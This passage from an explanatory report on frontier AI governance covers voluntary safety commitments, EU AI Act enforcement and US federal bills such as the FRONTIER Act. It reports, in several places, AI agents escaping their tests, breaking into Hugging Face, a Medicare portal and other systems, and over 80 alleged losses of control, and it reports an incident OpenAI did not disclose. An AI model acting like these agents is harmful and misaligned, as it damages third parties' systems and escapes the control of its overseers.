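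The board committee would find it hard to overrule Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and can replace its directors. The committee may still be useful, because it puts bad news in front of people who then can't claim ignorance.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but his signature doesn't make it law. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

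The White House's AI task force has at least followed up by agreeing on deadlines with the developers, according to LaCasse, who relies on reporting by Semafor. Companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses one. As of early December, no deadline had passed, so it is too soon to say whether the companies are keeping their promises.

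### The Dumfries House Principles

In September, King Charles III brought technology leaders together at Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks on a set of principles, which it published on 4 December. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants.

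Most of the ten headings in the "Machina Carta" are hard to disagree with. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists them all, including "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". The text under them is more specific. People should have a human to appeal to when AI plays a part in a high-stakes decision about their health, schooling, security or treatment by the courts. Decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty must remain human, and a ceremonial human signature is not enough. Developers should test rigorously before deployment, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*.

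Much of this is addressed to the wrong people, since armies, courts and hospitals, not OpenAI, decide whom to kill, convict or treat. The passage closest to the developers' own work concerns absolute limits on biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and self-replicating AI. According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), the text leaves these limits to an international agreement and adds that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account. It doesn't specify who would hold them to account.

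The principles include the sentence "Technical power confers no right to govern," which could have come from Schaake's book. Yet the companies helped to draft the principles in private, in a process that a hereditary monarch had started. Government representatives took part and Prime Minister Andy Burnham attended the launch, but no parliament voted on the text.

Reports disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories, but Freedom Bunker reports that none formally signed, and that royal sources took their part in the drafting and their presence at the reception as signs of voluntary support. The principles have no reporting requirement, and Thesis9 notes that no body checks whether companies follow them. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis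 of Google DeepMind said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation". The computer scientist Stuart Russell also welcomed the principles, but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep deciding alone what happens.

### How the promises score on the four tasks

| Promise | Setting rules | Checking compliance | Enforcing | Answering to the people affected |
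|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP v3.0 | Detailed, but Anthropic can rewrite it | Mostly Anthropic, with some external review | Anthropic's own management and board | Published reports, with redactions |
| White House Accord | Four general layers; companies work out the standards | Internal team and outside auditor | Board committee; no known penalty | No duty to publish findings |
| Dumfries House Principles | Broad values with some specific implications | Nobody | Nobody | Public text that critics can quote |
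| Embedded evaluators | None | Potentially strong | None, unless they can stop a test | Depends on what they may publish |

The promises do best in the first column because developers know their models better than any official does and can write a rule quickly. The White House Accord came about ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and few legislatures pass a technical statute that quickly. But a company can loosen a rule just as quickly when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did in February.

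Company promises are weakest on enforcement. Bad publicity can hurt a company that breaks its word, and a court may penalise one that misled its customers about its safety practices. But that legal risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a judge is unlikely to find that a company has breached "prudence at the frontier", while failure to run a particular test by a promised date is easy to show.

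The best argument for voluntary commitments is that they give legislators a draft to work from. GovAI credits safety frameworks with serving as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York, which make parts of the practice compulsory. A legislature that starts from a tested draft saves years and avoids requiring what companies cannot do. It can also add the penalty that the companies left out. But if the law lets each company keep choosing its own thresholds, a developer can comply by faithfully following a weak framework.

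## What can the European Union require of frontier developers?

The European Union's AI Act requires some of the practices that frontier developers had adopted on their own. It binds any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking it. The Act still leaves a lot of detail to the companies, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to models that a company is only testing.

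### The fight over foundation models

The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on the text. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft sorted AI systems by use. Software that ranked job applicants counted as high-risk and faced strict requirements, while a spam filter faced almost none. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because one model can do both jobs and its developer cannot know which a customer will choose.

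In June 2023 the Parliament adopted, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, a version of the law that gave duties to developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final law calls general-purpose AI models. These developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and during development. They would also have had to register their models in an EU database.

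In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper, which proposed that the EU regulate the uses of AI and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's capabilities and limitations, and there would be no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, and feared that heavy obligations would make both fall further behind their American rivals.

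Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only developers of the most capable models have to deal with large-scale risks. The Parliament won on the main point, because the code that the three governments wanted became a way for companies to show that they obey the law rather than a substitute for it.

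### What a developer has to do

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

Article 51 of the Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would qualify, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

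A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so they often know this before training ends. Article 55 sets out four duties briefly, and a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail.

| Duty in Article 55 | What a company that signs the Code promises |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Up-to-date tests, with independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
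| Assess and reduce systemic risks | A written safety framework, and a report on each model to the Commission, normally by the time of release |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | A first report within 2 to 15 days of learning of the incident, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | Security against theft by outsiders and by the company's own staff |

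Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but has to show its compliance in another way. A developer that releases a model under an open licence still has these duties if the model poses a systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

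The Code only partly prevents developers from complying by faithfully following a weak framework. Each signatory still decides how much risk it finds acceptable, but it has to justify that level to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and the Office can dispute the justification. Nobody outside the companies has that power under the White House Accord.

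### What happens if a developer fails

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these don't work, the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and get access to the model for its own evaluation under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model.

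The Commission can also fine a developer under Article 101, up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The €15 million ceiling applies when turnover is below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, that is 15% of a year's sales.

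These fines are maximums. The Commission has to show intent or negligence and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Even so, €600 million is far more than the $1 million per violation in California's SB 53.

Losing the EU market could cost more than the fine. If a fifth of the larger company's sales came from the EU, a ban on its models could cost it up to €4 billion a year. But a ban would also cut off every European hospital, bank and school that had built something on those models, which makes it hard for the Commission to use and makes the fine a more credible threat.

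Pressure from Washington also deters the Commission from using either. When Brussels announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission asking it to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

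### The AI Office's first months

The powers took effect days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies' systems during tests, told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model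 after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, because they had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", and it is unclear whether a company must answer a simple request. Euractiv says that companies must answer, but that the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls requests for information legally binding in general, but says that a simple request about AI systems creates no duty to reply, only a duty not to mislead. Even if a reply is optional, a company that wants to keep selling in Europe would be unwise to ignore the request.

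Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as targets. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered about their incidents insufficient and had demanded more. Virkkunen named no company in the speech Euronews quoted, and she listed the same subjects as in August, so Euronews may have identified two recipients of the August letters rather than a new step.

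The reporting duty has had mixed results. OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face with the AI Office, whereas California's law had not required one. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that the company filed no report about a May incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers made that incident public and said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the attempt. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into a makeshift chat room.

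OpenAI may have broken the AI Act's incident-reporting rule, but the rule is vague. The Act defines a "serious incident" by its result: a death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that escapes without causing damage is hard to fit into that list, although a regulator would want to know about it before another agent escapes. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

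For incidents that count as serious, the Code's deadlines improve on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare portal breach. If the portal had belonged to an EU government and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it within five days of learning about it.

The public learns little from this because the reports go to the AI Office, not to the people affected. The Commission says its rules have already forced companies to hand over information, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

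### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) combines this with two other definitions. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, and placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time. Read literally, these definitions mean that a model that has never left the laboratory has no provider and creates no duties, so the Act would not cover the kind of internal model that got loose at OpenAI.

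The Commission, however, told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The notification rule supports this reading, because it would be odd to make a developer notify the Commission about an unfinished model if the law did not apply to the model until release. For a model that a company later sells, the Commission probably has the better argument.

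The Commission has a weaker case for applying the Act's duties to a model that the developer never intends to sell. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could call a hacking test an internal process. If an agent broke into someone's server during the test, the Commission could answer that the test had affected people's rights.

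That answer covers only experiments that go wrong. Regnier made the limit explicit when he said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a developer suffers "a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market". On this view, the Act applies to an experiment only after the agent has escaped and done something in Europe. It would seem not to cover an agent that broke into an Australian server.

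Four members of the Parliament reject even this reading. They wrote that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, has also said that the AI Office can get access to models, run its own evaluations and recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". The two statements are compatible because the powers he lists are strongest once a model is on sale.

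Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on an answer. He calls the Act product legislation, and a product law usually starts to apply when someone offers the product. The EU's Court of Justice would eventually have to decide, probably after a developer challenged a fine, and that could take years. The Parliament and Council could settle the matter sooner by amending one definition.

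Even if the Commission is right about the law, its strongest remedy, withdrawing a model from the market, does nothing to a model that was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a developer can also announce that it has shut down one model and carry on with another. He suggests that regulators specify measures for the testing stage, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. Such measures would address what went wrong in July more directly than a withdrawal would.

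The EU does not require an independent safety certificate before a frontier model is released. The developer runs the tests, decides whether the risk is acceptable and releases the model. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are inadequate or if the office suspects a systemic risk, but the developer does not need its permission to release the model, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

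### Too few people, and a model it could not test

The AI Office has about 125 staff, The New Indian Express reported in October. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported the announcement of 38 additional staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. The current 125 also work on other matters, including transparency rules for chatbots.

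Schaake's doubts about whether the Office could find and pay the right people still look justified. The Office hires only EU citizens, which further limits its choice of candidates. *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, suggests dropping that requirement for key jobs. This would cost almost nothing, though some governments may not want a foreigner examining a model that can break into their networks.

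The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills, because of American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. More staff would not have solved this problem. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but fining a company for obeying its own government would start a dispute with that government and still not give the Commission access to the model.

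The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Office has no authority over them. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) reports that France, with support from Italy and Sweden, pushed to widen the national security exemption. Governments that wanted a binding law for companies were less willing to apply one to their own intelligence services, as Schaake would have predicted.

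### What the Omnibus postponed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The EU did this mainly because the technical standards that companies need to follow were not ready. The Parliament had backed a delay in March by 569 votes to 45, according to Mediafax's *Aplicațiile de tip nudifier, interzise. Parlamentul European, decizie privind Inteligența Artificială*. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. These bans have been in force since 2 December 2026.

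The delay did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It affects frontier AI indirectly, because many companies build their products on frontier models. If a company turns such a model into a hiring tool, the model's developer has duties now, while the seller of the tool has another year to meet the high-risk rules. Developers also have until 2 August 2027 to make models they released before 2 August 2025 comply.

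### Who pays the victim?

The fines go to the EU's budget. Somebody whose business an AI agent has damaged gets nothing from them and has to sue.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a Lyon bakery's server and wipes its orders and accounts, costing the owner €50,000. Under ordinary fault-based law, she has to prove that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused her loss. The evidence is in the developer's logs, which she can't see and might not understand.

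The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for damage caused by AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty of care and that an AI system's output had caused the damage, a court could presume that the breach had led to the output unless the company disproved it. A court could also order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system.

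The baker would have gained less from this than the directive's supporters imply. The right to evidence covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent is not automatically one. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the judge thought the link was excessively difficult to prove. The baker would still have had to show that the developer was at fault. But the presumption could have spared her an expensive argument about what went on inside a neural network, which might have made a €50,000 claim worth bringing.

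The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive. Jozef Síkela, a member of the Commission, later said that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", with no agreement in sight. National governments had some grounds for reluctance, since civil liability is mostly national law and they had just agreed to a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and eases the burden of proof. But that law compensates individuals for injuries and private losses, so it would not pay for a bakery's business records. Gori notes that it also lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will, which is roughly what OpenAI would say about its agents.

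### The Parliament's debate in October

Parliament returned to liability on 22 October 2026, when it debated global AI governance in Strasbourg. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes broad agreement on talking to the United States and China, but very little on what Europe should do at home.

Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Dario Amodei's essay. She was partly criticizing the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, who had taken up Amodei's theme in September and offered to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss the pace of development. Another German Green, Sergey Lagodinsky, wanted a binding "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China.

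Axel Voss, a German conservative, called for compulsory testing before AI systems enter the market, incident notification and liability rules, under an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one. Compulsory testing would go further than the AI Act does, which makes it a notable proposal from the centre-right. In a separate interview, Benifei argued that the Act's fines may punish a company without compensating anyone, and that without the liability directive victims still have to prove fault and causation when a machine has made the decision.

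Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the same centre-right group as Voss, had helped negotiate the Omnibus. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. She argued that Europe could shape the global rules only if it also led in building the technology. Lagodinsky replied that agents were escaping from their tests and getting better at hacking.

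Earlier that month, the Parliament's Constitutional Affairs Committee had backed a proposal for an international AI agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. According to Таралеж's *ЕП*, the committee's draft report tried to satisfy both camps by asking for guarantees of safe development without needless limits on innovation. Most of the report concerns the EU's own institutions. It says AI should not replace the political responsibility of humans, and it proposes a small "observatory" inside the Parliament to help committees assess AI laws once they are in force. The observatory resembles the expert service Schaake wants for legislators.

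The full Parliament later adopted the text by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. As a resolution, it does not bind the Commission or any developer. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so its members have to keep asking the Commission to bring back the liability directive.

### Is the Act holding Europe back?

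Kokalari has support from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness named regulation as a significant obstacle. After meeting officials and companies in Paris and Brussels, GMF found that fragmented capital markets, expensive energy, the loss of skilled people and too little computing power were more immediate barriers. It adds that the AI Act can hardly explain Europe's lag when many of the Act's provisions do not yet apply. That goes a little too far, since investors plan ahead and a law can put them off before it takes effect.

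ECFR's *Regulate or stagnate* (2025) calls the conflict between regulation and innovation false, because companies benefit from clear common rules. That benefit is a good reason to have one European law instead of 27 national ones, but the one law could still be too strict for start-ups.

The objection also lumps together two sets of rules. The high-risk rules, which the Omnibus has postponed, will affect thousands of ordinary companies, many of them small. The systemic-risk rules affect the few companies that train models above 10^25 FLOP. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, and they must follow the same rules as Mistral to sell in the EU. Mistral does have one disadvantage, because an American company that finds the rules too burdensome can stay out of the European market and Mistral realistically cannot. But Mistral signed the Code, and Meta did not, although it has far more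 money for lawyers.

Kokalari also claims that Europe must lead in developing AI to shape the rules, which is only partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code even though Europe was behind, presumably because they wanted European customers. The size of its market gives the EU influence over companies that want to sell there. That influence helps much less when the EU needs a model that Washington won't release. The months of waiting for Mythos would have mattered less if a European developer had built a comparable model.

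## Why has the US Congress passed no frontier AI law, and what would its bills do?

Most of the companies covered by the EU's systemic-risk rules are American, so Congress could regulate them more directly than the EU can. Members of both parties have proposed a law to do so, but as of early December 2026 Congress has not passed one. They disagree about how strict it should be, but they have fought hardest over what should happen to state law. California, New York and Illinois have written their own rules for frontier developers, and industry groups want a federal law that would replace them.

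### Ceilings and floors

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. A federal ceiling bars stricter state rules, while a federal floor displaces only weaker ones.

For example, a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026 requires developers of large models to have an independent auditor review whether they follow their own safety policies, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. If Congress required developers to publish such policies but not to have them audited, the stricter Illinois requirement would survive if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

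Supporters of a ceiling point out that companies train one model for the whole country. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned of falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. There is also a democratic argument, since a training rule passed in California in effect governs Texans, who don't elect California's legislature. But this argument supports having a federal rule rather than no rule.

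Opponents reply that the states have acted while Congress stalled. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in a statement that restricting state lawmakers would be "a generational mistake". If a federal ceiling proved too low, only Congress could raise it, and its record so far suggests that it would take a long time to do so.

### From a moratorium to a bipartisan draft

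Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the first attempt at pre-emption, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them. Republicans put a version of it into a large budget bill, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and made states with such laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme.

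An executive order can direct federal lawyers and money, but it cannot repeal a state law. Reports differ on whether the administration has used the order to challenge a state law in court. Broadband Breakfast describes a Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado replaced with a milder law on 14 May before any court had ruled. An AP story from June, carried by Fox 32 Chicago, reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state. It also reported that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

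On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House opposed any new federal body to write AI rules and preferred existing regulators and "industry-led standards" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). It argued that states should not regulate AI development because this is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers.

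Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and pass an independent audit every six months. These duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

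The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators wrote to Congress demanding that it remove the pre-emption clause. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), so opposition to the clause crosses party lines.

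### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The legislative history in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on Thursday, 23 July, though the text carries a print date of 22 July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) instead dates the bill to June, the month of the draft, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* gives a Tuesday, which would be 21 July.

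The June draft limited its bar on state laws to three years. The bar in H.R. 9925 is narrower but would last until Congress repealed it.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
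| Large frontier developer | One with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly compliance audit; report on the risks of models in internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period | Have a licensed outside body assess whether its framework is good enough, at least every six months |

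A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, including minimum requirements for frameworks. This official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which looks like a mistake. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 and fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous.

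### Audits

The yearly audit would check only whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. The six-monthly assessment for very large developers is meant to close that gap. The developer would choose and pay the assessor, as companies do under the White House Accord, but the Under Secretary would license the assessor and could revoke the licence. The assessor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

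The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects $300 billion in benefits from a model and puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 2%. The expected loss is $200 billion, so the model would pass. If the assessor puts the chance at 4%, the expected loss is $400 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to tell 2% from 4%, so the result would depend heavily on who made the estimate.

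ARI objects, mostly correctly, that the bill leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with the developer. The assessor could recommend changes and alert the government, but it could not block a release. The assessor would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. A careless assessor might lose its licence but would not have to compensate anyone.

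### Incident reports

Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical incident, with no minimum level of harm. It doesn't define the phrase, but both of OpenAI's 2026 incidents would probably count. OpenAI might also have had to report each of the more than 80 losses of control that California's complaint alleges.

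The bill would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If OpenAI had taken as long to tell the Commerce Department about the Medicare breach as it took to tell Australia, it would have missed the deadline by about 25 days and risked a penalty of up to $25 million. But the bill would not have required OpenAI or the Commerce Department to warn Australia. The reports would be confidential, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. Congress would get only anonymised annual summaries, starting by January 2028.

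### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts no more than 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
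2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

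Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

This resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft, but the conditions for using it are demanding. The bill uses the same threshold as California's SB 53, which is mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of it, although a bold Secretary might have argued that the next escape could reach it. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, responded to the break-in by seeking new language on containing models.

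The same part of the bill would restrict the president by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official to limit a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, an AI law research group, thinks such a statute is needed because the government, apparently caught by surprise, has already improvised a response against one company, using powers not designed for frontier AI and giving the company no due process.

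### What would happen to state law?

Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive because it relies on consumer protection and nuisance law.

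ARI fears that courts could read the clause more broadly than intended, and the bill's wording supports that worry. Its incident-reporting part covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't limited to frontier models or catastrophes. The clause might therefore void a state law requiring the maker of a hospital's diagnostic software to report dangerous errors. The word "new" is also unclear, because a court would have to decide whether duties that California already imposes are new.

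ARI's complaint about timing is also correct. Section 9(b) has no delayed start, so states would lose these powers on the day the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year before their first compliance audit. The assessments of very large developers would come later still, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence.

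Under the bill, any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, so ARI goes slightly too far when it says whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. But the bill doesn't protect employees from losing their jobs for reporting, whereas the June draft contained whistleblower protections.

Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of a version with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models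 with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor would replace California's 15-day deadline for reporting most critical incidents with the federal 72-hour one. It would be harder to apply to a state law that is weaker on deadlines but stricter on audits, because someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single rules. A floor would also leave developers with different duties in different states, which they hoped a federal law would end.

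### The rival bills

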